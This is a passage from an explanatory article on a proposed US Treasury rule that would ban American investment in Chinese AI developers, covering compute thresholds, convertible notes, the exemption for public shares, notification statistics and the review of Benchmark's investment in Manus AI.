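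Suppose an American fund wants to buy shares directly from a chatbot developer in Hangzhou. The developer is not on a government list, and its best model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train and has no listed end use. If the fund completes the purchase in December 2026, it must report the deal within 30 days. If it waits until the proposed rule takes effect, it cannot invest. The ban would not apply retroactively to the December purchase, but a second investment in the same company would be a new transaction.

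Convertible notes, which are loans that an investor can later exchange for shares, carry more risk because the act lists the conversion of debt into equity as a separate transaction. A fund that buys a convertible note now might therefore be unable to convert it in 2028, unless the final rule protects earlier holdings.

The act still exempts publicly traded shares. An American could buy shares on an exchange in Alibaba, which develops some of China's largest models, while a venture fund could not put $1 million into the complaint-sorting start-up. The exemption fits Treasury's view that the danger is the help investors give to private companies, but it shows that the ban would depend little on what a company's AI can do.

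Comments on the proposal are due on December 7, 2026. Commenters who want to keep compute thresholds, raise them or tie them to the largest training runs would first have to persuade Treasury that it needs thresholds at all. Early reactions concerned the program as a whole. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities as surely as technology transfer can. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, expected a fairly long process ending in stricter enforcement.

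### How the current definition has worked

Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, or fewer than five a month. According to the department, they came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, entrepreneurs and individual investors. The total combines AI with semiconductors and does not separate deals that investors reported because of the 10^23 compute threshold from those they reported because of a model's end use, such as robotics.

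The act requires Treasury to send its first annual report to Congress by June 18, 2027, 18 months after enactment. The report may provide better evidence of how the compute and end-use tests have worked, because it must list the past year's notifications and describe which elements of each transaction made it notifiable. Treasury may put some of this in a classified annex. If Treasury adopts the proposed ban on schedule, it could abolish both tests before the report comes out.

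Treasury also wrote in October 2026 that it had been "closely monitoring" investments that were possibly prohibited or that investors had failed to report. It named no company or penalty in that account.

Treasury did review the American venture firm Benchmark's investment in Manus AI, a Chinese start-up that had moved its legal home to Singapore. Rhodium Group writes that Treasury struggled to justify the review after the move, so the obstacle was the company's nationality and not the compute behind its product. Treasury now proposes to count the place where a company carries out its main business activities as a principal place of business, regardless of its formal headquarters. A start-up registered in Singapore with all its engineers in Beijing would then probably count as Chinese.
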